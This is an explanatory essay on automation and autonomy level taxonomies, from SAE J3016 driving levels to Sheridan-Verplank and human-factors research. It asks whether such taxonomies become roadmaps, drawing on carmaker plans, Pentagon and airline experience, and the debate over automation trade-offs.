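# How autonomy level taxonomies turn into roadmaps that push toward more autonomy

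## What is an autonomy level taxonomy, and what would make it a roadmap?

An autonomy level taxonomy sorts systems into named or numbered categories by how much they do without a person. Engineers have written such taxonomies for cars, and AI researchers have written them for software agents and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The best known is SAE J3016, the driving-automation standard of SAE International, an association of engineers. It has six levels, starting at Level 0, where a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, but at either level the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person has to take over after an alert. Level 4 is also limited to defined conditions, but nobody has to take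 over. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that its level numbers imply no hierarchy of "relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment", so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Carmakers nonetheless use the levels to lay out roadmaps. Lucid (2025), an American maker of electric cars, announced a "roadmap" that begins at L2++ and leads to a Level 4 car for private buyers. Toyota presented its own roadmap on 27 August 2026, with "Level 2++" passenger cars from 2028, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*. It is also preparing Level 4 for its commercial vehicles by 2030, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*. The SAE standard has no Level 2++, and Barbara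 Wendling, who chaired the committee that wrote it, had told SAE's own magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that "there is no such thing as Level 2-Plus".

The levels were written as a vocabulary, but some of the people who use them treat them as a timetable. It is much harder to tell whether the levels helped produce that timetable, since Toyota and Lucid might have wanted to build exactly these cars without them.

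### Automation, autonomy and permission

Automation is easy to define. SAE International follows the Oxford English Dictionary in defining it as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labour, so a dishwasher counts as automation.

Autonomy is harder to define. The SAE committee notes that researchers in robotics and AI have long used "autonomous" for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". But the committee declines to use the word for cars, because a car that depends on outside communication for important functions is not self-sufficient, and because autonomy in law means self-government, whereas a driving system runs on algorithms and follows its user's commands. People still use the word, mostly to mean how much a system does without a person.

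Ability and authority are different things, and they often don't match. An employee may be able to read, negotiate and sign a contract competently but work at a firm where only directors may sign. If the firm makes her a director, her allowed autonomy jumps even though her ability hasn't changed. A new clerk with far less skill may still be allowed to order stationery without asking anyone.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, base a procedure on this parallel in *Separating Capability from Permission*. It is meant for deciding how much autonomy to give AI agents (software that plans and takes actions toward a goal) inside a large company. The procedure uses two five-level scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company lets it do. Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which limits how high its permission can go. Then they ask how much damage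 the agent could cause, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it, and they choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the application goes back for redesign. An agent that commits changes to a code repository can be given fairly high autonomy because a programmer can roll the changes back, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant can't, however capable it is.

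The driving levels don't fit neatly on either scale. A manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International is explicit that no set of tests can determine the level. A prototype that the manufacturer intends as Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel, ready to intervene. The level therefore describes how the manufacturer intends to divide the driving between person and machine. Even before anyone draws up a plan, that division might go beyond both what the car can reliably do and what it is currently allowed to do.

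### What kind of scale the levels form

What a number means depends on the type of scale. On a nominal scale, numbers are only labels, as with bus routes. On an ordinal scale, they also show order, as with places in a race, but not the size of the gaps. The runner-up may have finished a second behind the winner or an hour. On an interval scale, the gaps are equal. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, and 15 is exactly halfway between 10 and 20.

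One way to identify a scale's type is to check which changes to its numbers lose information. On a nominal scale, any one-to-one relabeling preserves the information. On an ordinal scale, the new numbers must also keep the original order. On an interval scale, they must come from a formula of the form f(x) = ax + b, with a greater than zero, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8 and add 32).

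Now try it on the driving levels. Renumber them 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 50, and every definition still works, so the levels are not an interval scale and "Level 2.5" has no meaning. The committee rules out fractions for a related reason: either the driver must stand ready to take over or the driver need not, and there is no halfway. ("Level 2++" is a slightly different mistake. It doesn't require equal gaps, only room for another rung, and the committee left none.)

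Shuffling the numbers at random would, however, lose information. With the original numbering, a reader who knows that one feature is Level 2 and another is Level 4 can tell which leaves more for the person to do. This is awkward for the committee, whose official position is that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal". Going up from Level 0, the system takes on either steering or speed control, then both, then the whole moment-to-moment task of driving, then the fallback (what happens when the system can't continue), and finally every condition in which a person could drive. Each level keeps what the one below had and adds to it. The committee even lists, among its changes to an earlier German scheme, distinctions that "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels".

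So "nominal" is too strong, but the committee has a point, because categories can be ordered in one respect and not in another. A restaurant that marks its curries with one to five chillies ranks them by heat, not by quality, although some diners will choose the five-chilli curry because it is the hottest.

The driving levels are ordered by human involvement, and a higher level can be technically easier to build than a lower one. Driverless shuttles have carried airport passengers for decades on enclosed tracks, where nothing else can get in the way, and they count as Level 4. SAE International points out that a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The levels track merit even less closely than difficulty. Automatic emergency braking is outside the taxonomy because it acts only for a moment, so a carmaker could make a car considerably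 safer without raising its level.

### From description to plan

People use a taxonomy descriptively when they say what a thing is, for example that a feature is Level 3 because it needs a driver on standby, and prescriptively when they say what a thing ought to be. The SAE committee's first guiding principle was to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". The committee gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over. Such a feature does not meet the definition of Level 4, but it does not follow that the feature is "unsafe". The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), rewords the short descriptions of the levels and includes a note that the document is not a safety standard.

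A roadmap is a plan that names future states and the order or dates in which somebody means to reach them. J3016 provides names for the states. Toyota added the dates and the intention without having to change the standard, so a disclaimer in the standard can't settle how people outside will use it.

A roadmap can also plan progress within a single level. A carmaker could plan a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, then one for full motorway speed, then one that also works in heavy rain. Engineers call such conditions the operational design domain. Widening it is real progress for the person in the car, but the feature stays at Level 3. A company that reports its progress in levels would have nothing to announce during those years. It is plausible, though not yet established, that a numbering scheme therefore favours plans that raise the level over plans that widen the domain.

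Some staged schemes are meant as goals from the start. A maturity model sets out stages through which an organisation ought to improve, with the best at the top, so a manager who aims for the next level is using the model as intended. The classic example is the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed to judge how well organisations run software projects. Its five levels go from "initial", where success depends on improvisation and individual effort, to "optimizing", where the organisation keeps improving its own methods.

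Anyone who publishes a maturity model is claiming that the top level is worth reaching, so critics can ask for the reasons. Someone who publishes a description makes no such claim and usually offers no reasons, so readers who turn it into a goal adopt one that nobody has argued for. Wendling told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering that J3016 is a convention and "could be other than it is". That is fine for a vocabulary, but slightly alarming if readers treat the highest level as a goal.

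Some schemes fall between a taxonomy and a roadmap. Zheng and colleagues' permission scale is prescriptive, since its purpose is to decide what an agent may do. But a company can move an agent down the scale as well as up, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to sit in the lowest three of its five levels. Each agent has an appropriate level, which need not be the highest.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

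The complaint that these taxonomies push toward more autonomy combines four claims, and each could be true even if the next is false.

In the mildest reading, the ranking reading, people take a higher level to be better or more advanced. Surveys and experiments can test this. A good experiment would give two groups identical descriptions of several cars, add the level numbers for only one group, and ask everyone which car is the most advanced and which they would most like to own. If the group shown the numbers chose higher-level cars more often, the numbers would be contributing to the ranking. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that the taxonomy enters into users' decisions about which vehicle to buy. That makes a ranking reading more likely but does not establish it, because a buyer could also consult the levels to avoid Level 3.

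Target use is the claim that a company, an industry or a government has stated a plan to reach a named level. Documents such as Lucid's announcement are enough to establish it. Calling an existing product Level 2 doesn't count, and neither does forecasting that Level 4 will arrive by some year without intending to build it. Target use can also occur without the ranking reading. For example, an executive might privately think Level 4 is no better than Level 2 but aim for it because investors like it.

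The counterfactual effect is the difference between what people built with the taxonomy and what they would have built without it. Evidence for this effect is hard to find because nobody can observe the world without the taxonomy. Dates help a little. SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014, so it could not have influenced earlier plans for driverless cars, though an older scheme might have. Comparisons between similar industries with and without numbered levels would help more. The best evidence would be internal records showing that engineers dropped a design they otherwise preferred, or that a funder rejected a project, because it would not have raised the level.

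All such evidence has to overcome a strong rival explanation, which is money. A driverless taxi saves the driver's wages, whatever anyone calls it. The taxonomy's effect might also be small, changing the wording of a press release but nothing in the car, or it might help to limit autonomy. For example, if a legislature attached heavy new duties to Level 3, some carmakers would presumably stay at Level 2.

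To claim that a taxonomy caused harm, one must show that it had a counterfactual effect and judge that the effect was bad on balance. Crash records can show that a Level 2 system is dangerous, but the taxonomy is to blame only if it changed what the company built or how drivers used it. The losses may also be hard to see, since a driver aid that nobody funded has no crash records and no customers who would miss it. These losses must be weighed against any benefits. SAE International observes that, for someone who cannot drive, only a Level 5 car would meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for a driver. If the existence of a numbered Level 4 brought a driverless shuttle to a town without buses two years early, that would be a counterfactual effect of the taxonomy, and the passengers would probably consider it a good one.

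## What happened when earlier levels of automation were used to guide design?

Engineers were numbering levels of automation more than thirty years before SAE International numbered them for cars. The best-known early scale is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching depths where the work became very dangerous, and no robot of the time could do it alone, so the practical option was to split the job between a person and a computer. At MIT, where Sheridan and Verplank worked, a student was building an arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box. The operator could then start the routine with one button and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

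With a machine like that, the computer's share of the work changes from minute to minute, and it helps to have names for the possibilities. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten. Sheridan later reprinted the scale in slightly different words, and Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces the later version, which runs roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
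| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts without asking, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts without asking, and reports if the person wants to know |
| 9 | Acts without asking, and reports if it decides to |
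| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

From Level 7 upward, the computer acts without human approval, and the levels differ mainly in how much information the person gets about what it did. An engineer could move a system from Level 7 to Level 9 by removing a report, without making the machine more capable. It is therefore odd that people later treated the levels as stages of progress.

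The psychologists who took up the idea in the 1990s worried mostly about how automation affected the person using it. Someone who only watches an automatic system tends to lose track of what it is doing and then copes badly when it fails, which researchers call being "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris ran an experiment in 1995 with five levels, from no automation to full automation, and Gawron reports that people gave the highest share of correct responses under manual control and the lowest under full automation. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley treated full automation as part of the problem and proposed intermediate levels as a remedy.

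### One system, several levels

Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly covers decisions, but a control task has other parts. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the task into four functions: watching the displays, coming up with options, choosing one and carrying it out. A designer can give each function to the person, the computer or both, and each level in their taxonomy is one combination of these assignments.

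In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave each of four functions its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. They offered the model as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far, on the grounds that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

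In a hospital system, a monitor might pick out abnormal readings by itself and a program might turn them into a likely diagnosis for the doctor to check. The doctor then chooses the treatment without help, and a pump delivers the drug automatically. The level of automation is high for gathering information, intermediate for analysis, lowest for deciding and high for acting. The system has no overall level, and averaging the four would be meaningless because the levels are only ordinal.

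Some pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked by how automated they are. One system can be called more automated than another if it is at least as automated on all four functions and more automated on at least one. But suppose one program makes the whole diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor, while another leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and suggests a few treatments. The first does more of the analysis and the second more of the deciding, and the model provides no way to weigh one against the other. Anyone who plans to raise the level of automation in such a system therefore has to specify which function they mean.

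Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level of automation as a choice for each task, which can later shift from the one the designer first chose as needs change.

### The Pentagon's roadmaps

American military planners used the levels as steps anyway. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy". It had also seen the armed services, and even separate groups within one service, spend a good deal of time and money defining autonomy and drawing up roadmaps for their vehicles. The milestones in these roadmaps were the functions a computer would need to qualify for a given level. Planners were therefore using levels as targets before J3016 existed.

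The task force thought most of the roadmaps derived from popularised versions of Sheridan's scale. Sheridan meant it to describe how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment in a mission, but planners read it as a list of things to build. They assumed that a vehicle has a single level, that automating means handing a complete task to the computer, and that each level is harder to achieve than the one below. But a drone may hold its course by itself while an operator aims the camera and a commander decides whether to change the plan, which puts it at several levels at once, and the mix changes when it lands.

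According to the Defense Science Board, treating levels as a "developmental roadmap" had "created a focus on machines, rather than on the human-machine system". Programmers worked on the functions named in the milestones and gave less attention to the displays and tools that let an operator tell whether the vehicle is still doing what the mission needs. The resulting designs worked in the situations their builders had planned for but broke down in others, and the services had to add staff to compensate. The board's task force advised the Pentagon to abandon levels and use a framework that sets out who does what in each phase of a mission.

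Here the task force goes beyond target use and claims that the levels changed what engineers built and made it worse. It had unusual access and was describing programmes it had reviewed, but in making this claim it named no vehicle whose design had gone wrong for this reason, and it did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. It also gave other explanations for much the same faults. The services had rushed unmanned systems into recent wars with little time for training or testing, and they bought them through procedures made for hardware, when most of the difficulty was in the software. Those conditions might have produced brittle machines even in a programme with no levels. The claim that levels made designs worse is therefore an informed judgement by people well placed to make one, rather than a measured effect.

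The task force also wanted more autonomy at every rank, up to the mission commander's planning tools. This complicates any attempt to cite it against autonomy. The Pentagon had asked it to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively", and it concluded that the services were not making full use of proven technology for automatic take-off and landing, for following a route, or for returning to base after losing contact.

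The task force even suspected that the levels were slowing the adoption of autonomy. Commanders who thought of autonomy as a box that takes over from people were inclined to fear it, and talk of levels reinforced the fear. The task force answered that people supervise all such systems to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous machines, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. If the task force was right, the roadmaps led engineers toward the wrong kind of autonomy and made commanders less willing to accept any. That distorts design, but it doesn't obviously lead to more autonomy.

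### Airlines that tried a ladder and dropped it

Airlines met the same difficulty in their instructions to pilots. Gawron notes that some operators recognise just three levels of automation in an aircraft. A pilot can fly by hand, have the autopilot follow short-term instructions, or leave the autopilot connected for hours to the flight management computer, which holds the whole route.

A working group on cockpit automation interviewed airlines about their automation policies for *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Several airlines had started with explicit levels of automation in a simple, rigid hierarchy, but after training and flying with them, they concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off separately, in many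 combinations. A pilot who steers by hand while the automatic throttle controls the speed is not clearly at a higher or lower level than one who controls the speed by hand while the autopilot steers. These airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation, and stopped defining the combinations as levels.

The working group also found policies that required pilots to use the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances. Such a rule comes close to treating higher levels as better, although the group did not say that numbered levels had led to the policies, and an airline could have other reasons for wanting the automation on. By contrast, another airline told pilots to fly precision approaches by hand, using a display projected in their line of sight, even when the aircraft could have landed itself. In its experience, pilots who were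 already flying were more ready to abandon the landing and climb away than pilots who had been watching the autopilot.

The FAA report shows that the levels described the cockpit poorly and that the people using them noticed. It is weaker evidence about the levels' consequences, because it gives no figures on whether flying got safer after the airlines dropped them. It probably helped that the levels were easy to drop. An airline can rewrite a manual in a few months, whereas an armed service that has spent years building toward a level has much more to lose by admitting that the level was the wrong goal.

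Something similar happened in oil drilling. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* describes a 2014 workshop at which Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented both Sheridan and Verplank's levels and Endsley and Kaber's. A technical group on drilling automation had been discussing them for five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room was finding the idea useful, and nobody was. This was only one workshop, but the people there were working on automation.

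### Do the levels predict how people perform?

A scale can be a bad roadmap and still be useful to designers, if they can predict from a system's level how well people will work with it. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to help while it worked and to leave people worse off when it failed, which they called the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls).

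The experiments had measured very different things, from the time taken to spot a fault to the accuracy of a decision, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

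Four conditions make six pairs. If five pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means that the rankings match completely, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that there is no overall tendency. Averaged over the experiments that had measured each outcome, the results were:

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ |
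| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The evidence for the first is strong. The workload result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the situation awareness result just reaches it. Some individual experiments showed the opposite. In Endsley and Kaber's, for instance, situation awareness improved and people felt busier as automation increased.

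The pattern was stronger in six experiments where automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do about it. In these experiments, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although few of them measured recovery. Onnasch and colleagues advised designers who worry about recovery to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no middle level below which automation brings benefits without costs, which counts against the simple advice that medium levels are best.

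If the trade-off is real, there is no best level in general, at the top or anywhere else. Suppose that automation fails on a fraction p of the occasions when people use it, that moving up a level gains G on each ordinary occasion, and that it adds a loss L to each failure. Moving up then pays only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If the higher level of automation fails once in a thousand uses, it is worth having unless the extra loss from a failure is at least 999 times the gain from a successful use. A failure in a chemical plant could easily cause that much loss, but it is hard to imagine a spelling checker doing so. A roadmap that moves up the levels regardless leaves out both the probability of failure and the extra loss a failure causes.

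### The argument over students and operators

It is unclear whether the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned a task for the study. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four experiments had used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance was better in one of these four experiments, worse in another and no different in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect on it.

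In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews worked through their procedures under four conditions, ranging from manual work to the most automated version of a computerised system that helped them. At higher degrees of automation, crews dealt with a failure no worse and had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". Their doubts had been building for some time, and *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists a run of their automation experiments going back to 1997, most of them in the same Norwegian simulator laboratory.

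Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, conceded that their 2014 analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, but did not accept that the nuclear study had filled that gap. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automation fails, but the failure in the simulator seems to have been in a plant valve. The computerised procedures kept working, so it would not be surprising if they helped people deal with the broken valve.

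Their other objections vary in weight. The test of situation awareness asked which readings were important at a given point, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had brushed them aside. With eight crews in each arrangement of the experiment, a real difference might not have shown up. And the study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare good times with bad. (Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 summary of what appears to be the same experiment had listed a zero for routine performance.)

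The point about the valve seems right, and it means the nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. But it doesn't show that the effect holds for trained crews, since most of the evidence still comes from students. Wickens and colleagues themselves called the question open. Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industry, is less careful, presenting the trade-offs as clear and citing the 2014 analysis for them. In 2024 the two camps were still arguing about what should count as an automation failure in an experiment.

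### Whether to keep the levels

By then the people who had built the taxonomies were debating whether to keep them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of a research journal that opened with a long paper by David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 taxonomy. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber admitted that the experiments conflict and the models are imprecise. He wrote that if nobody can connect the levels to how people perform, they have "little import in terms of systems design". But he found them useful and did not want to discard them before somebody had a replacement.

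*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) proposes a remedy: describe how people respond to each level, so that researchers can build finer frameworks for designers, such as a more detailed version of the SAE driving levels. Kaber had also pointed to SAE International's adoption of a taxonomy as a sign that levels are useful. This is weak support, because a committee can agree on a vocabulary without evidence that it improves designs. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, was more hopeful and argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

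Jamieson and Skraaning thought that 65 years, counting from the first attempts to divide tasks between people and machines, was long enough to wait for an idea to mature. They accepted rough beginnings, borrowing Sheridan's 2000 image of a bridge builder who has to start from intuition before moving on to objective tools. But they complained that researchers had never moved on, and that the levels had narrowed what designers think about. To study how automation should work with people, researchers in this tradition raise or lower only the level of automation and measure what happens to performance, awareness and workload.

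When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, one question that came up was whether operators should deal with many small automated agents, each running one part of the plant, or with a single agent that speaks for all of them. Another was whether one member of the crew should talk to the automation or everyone should hear the exchange. Two control rooms could be at the same level of automation and differ completely on both points, and they found nothing useful about either in the research on levels.

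## What do the driving-automation levels say, and how are they read?

Earlier scales of automation were hard to apply because one machine usually fit several levels at once. J3016 avoids this problem by assigning levels to features rather than vehicles. SAE International describes a car with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 feature that parks the car after the driver gets out. The car operates at the level of whichever feature the driver has switched on, or at Level 0 if they are all off.

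### Five questions

A designer can find the level of any single feature with at most five yes-or-no questions. Six carmakers, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, used them as a flow chart in a joint research project that began in 2013, and Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, presents the chart. J3016 sorts features by the same five criteria. In table form:

| Question, in order | Answer that settles it | Level | What the person still has to do |
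| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the feature control steering or speed for a sustained time? | No | 0 | All the driving |
| Does it control both? | No | 1 | Either steer or manage the speed, and do everything in the next row |
| Does the driver have to supervise it in normal operation? | Yes | 2 | Watch the road, be ready to take over, keep to the feature's conditions |
| Does it rely on the driver to take over when something goes wrong? | Yes | 3 | Be ready to take over, keep to the conditions |
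| Does it work only under limited conditions? | Yes | 4 | Keep to the conditions |
| (Same question) | No | 5 | Nothing |

Each level above Level 2 removes one item from the last column. Level 3 removes the driver's duty to watch the road, Level 4 removes the duty to be ready to take over, and Level 5 removes the limit on the conditions in which the system can drive.

Tellis compares one feature at three of the levels. A car is driving itself in a traffic jam when debris falls off a truck ahead, which is outside the conditions the feature was built for. At Level 2, the system does not have to detect the debris, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road. At Level 3, the system has to detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for a driver who has stopped paying attention to take over. At Level 4, the system has to find a safe place to stop by itself, and it may keep control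 while a handover would be dangerous.

A higher level of driving automation isn't always harder to build than a lower one. According to Tellis, Level 3 needs the same sensing as Level 4, except that it doesn't have to find a safe place to stop. But it also needs a way to get an inattentive driver to take over in time, which Tellis thought still "requires invention". A Level 4 feature doesn't need this, so a company might reasonably skip Level 3.

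Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, but the chart includes only six. Some of the missing combinations make no sense, but the chart also leaves out some sensible designs. In one such design, a person steers while a computer watches the road and intervenes only to prevent a crash. This reverses the roles in Level 2, and it may well be the better arrangement, since people are poor at watching automation for long periods. The chart classifies this system as Level 0, however well it works, because the computer's control is only momentary.

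### The German and American schemes

The interest in what is left for the driver came partly from a legal problem. German traffic law required drivers to control their vehicles and watch the road attentively, and the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) wanted to know whether automated driving was compatible with that. The lawyers needed a list of what the driver would still be doing. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, supplied one in a table of five degrees of automation, which had names but no numbers. The table is dated September 2010 and appeared in English in 2013.

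Even "full automation", the highest degree in the German scheme by Gasser and colleagues, did not cover driving everywhere. Their example was a motorway feature that works up to a certain speed and brakes to a standstill if the driver ignores a request to take over. They also treated speed as a separate dimension, because a slow car can stop sooner and is easier to automate.

In the German report, Gasser and colleagues cite a 2008 German conference paper whose title means "Roadmap to Automated Driving". At least one engineer was therefore drawing up a roadmap for driverless cars before anyone had published the German, American or SAE levels, which is a small piece of evidence about whether the levels led to the roadmaps.

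In 2013 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published a scheme with levels numbered 0 to 4 in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. The statement comes closer than the German report to describing a path. NHTSA placed the levels on a "continuum", called crash-avoidance systems the building blocks of a possible driverless vehicle, and expected Level 3 and 4 systems to grow out of Level 2 technology. It also counted automatic braking as Level 1, whereas J3016 leaves such safety devices out, so under NHTSA's scheme a carmaker could raise a car's level by fitting one.

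The three schemes line up roughly like this:

| What the person does | BASt | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the driving | Driver only | 0 | 0, no automation |
| Steers or controls speed | Assisted | 1 | 1, driver assistance |
| Watches constantly | Partial automation | 2 | 2, partial automation |
| Stands by | High automation | 3 | 3, conditional automation |
| Nothing, under limited conditions | Full automation | 4 | 4, high automation |
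| Nothing, anywhere | (none) | 4 | 5, full automation |

The SAE committee adopted most of the German scheme, numbered the levels and added a new one at the top. The German "full automation" became SAE's "high automation", and the word "full" moved up to Level 5. A developer whose motorway feature had been at the top of the German scale now had the same feature one level below the top of SAE's.

Level 5 doesn't require a car to drive everywhere. The car has to handle only roads and weather that a typically skilled driver could manage, so it may pull over in a white-out. A car that stays inside the United States for legal reasons can also qualify. Even so, it is doubtful that anyone needs one. Brad Templeton, a software developer who worked on Google's early driverless-car project, has been driven off-road through the African bush in pursuit of a leopard. In *Of the SAE's robocar "levels"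 only level 4 will be meaningful*, he doubts that there will ever be a market for a car that can do this by itself. On this view, Level 5 is useful mainly as a reminder that Level 4 cars can't go everywhere.

### "Step-wise progression"

SAE International announced J3016 with a two-sided flyer, *Automated Driving* (2014). The front lists the standard's merits, including "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels". The back has a warning that the levels are descriptive and "imply no particular order of market introduction".

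These two statements are compatible, because the levels can be defined as a progression without the technology having to develop in that order. But the flyer presents six steps from "no automation" to "full automation", and a hurried reader could easily take them for a forecast.

Later editions carry a stronger warning. In *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, Templeton recalls that the committee added language about order to its second edition partly at his urging. The flyer shows that, from the start, SAE International had at least denied that the levels gave the order of market introduction. By 2021 the committee had also denied that they indicated merit or sophistication, and was calling them nominal. The 2021 edition headed each definition "Level or Category", as if to offer readers an alternative to "level", but kept the numbers.

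The list of the person's remaining duties supports ordering the levels by human role, because each level's duties include all those of the next level up. But the list doesn't cover merit, and none of the five questions is about how often a feature crashes or whether anyone needs it.

Wendling, the committee's chair, gives an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless taxi's lane, and the taxi can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The taxi is Level 3 if somebody in the control centre steers it round with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends it instructions and it steers itself. Which is safer depends on the quality of the video link, the skill of the operator and the taxi's software, and the level doesn't record any of these.

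The 2021 text was a joint effort with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which wanted the industry to use one set of terms. According to its records, ISO listed its own version as due for revision from June 2023 to October 2025.

### A level records an intention

The manufacturer answers the five questions, since no set of tests could settle a feature's level. Suppose a car drives 500 miles in traffic while the person behind the wheel does nothing. It might be a Level 4 car, or a Level 2 car that happened to meet nothing it couldn't handle. The difference is what the manufacturer designed the car to do if something goes wrong on mile 501.

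The six carmakers found out how hard testing would be when they tried to devise test methods. They produced preliminary tests only for Level 2, partly because no Level 3 designs were public, and concluded that the possibilities at Level 3 and above were "virtually unlimited".

The level records what the manufacturer intended, so bad performance doesn't change it. A driver who falls asleep at Level 3 still has the job of standing by, and a Level 5 car that reaches a road it can't drive on is still Level 5. This is reasonable in a vocabulary, since a system that fails is still the same kind of system.

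A car's level is less helpful to anyone who wants to know how dangerous the car is. The test driver in a Level 4 prototype has to watch the road constantly and step in when necessary, just like a driver at Level 2, but the prototype still counts as Level 4. A cyclist next to the prototype would probably care more about how often the test driver has to take over, which the level doesn't show.

NHTSA's 2013 statement gives a different impression of how close Level 4 was. The agency knew of no Level 4 systems, and of no prototype that could run on public roads without a driver ready to take control. Under SAE's rule, needing a test driver would not by itself have kept a prototype out of Level 4.

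A promise to "reach Level 4" is therefore ambiguous. A company could keep it by carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel or, more easily, by putting an unfinished prototype on the road with a test driver inside. Wendling notes that a company claiming Level 3 for a feature that needs constant driver attention could be sued, and that its competitors would probably point out the error. That should discourage exaggerated claims about cars on sale, but it has less effect on claims about prototypes, because they have no customers to mislead.

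### Two scales in one number

The committee concedes that a system's role in the driving is independent of the conditions in which it can play that role, but that for simplicity the taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels".

The effect is easiest to see on a grid whose columns are the person's role (driving, supervising, standing by, riding as a passenger) and whose rows are the range of conditions, from a single car park to every road a person could drive. Level 3 takes up the whole standing-by column, from a slow traffic-jam feature to one that handles motorways in the rain. Level 4 takes up the passenger column except for the cell with unlimited conditions, which is Level 5. Going from Level 2 to Level 3 or from Level 3 to Level 4 therefore changes the person's role, while going from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only the range of conditions.

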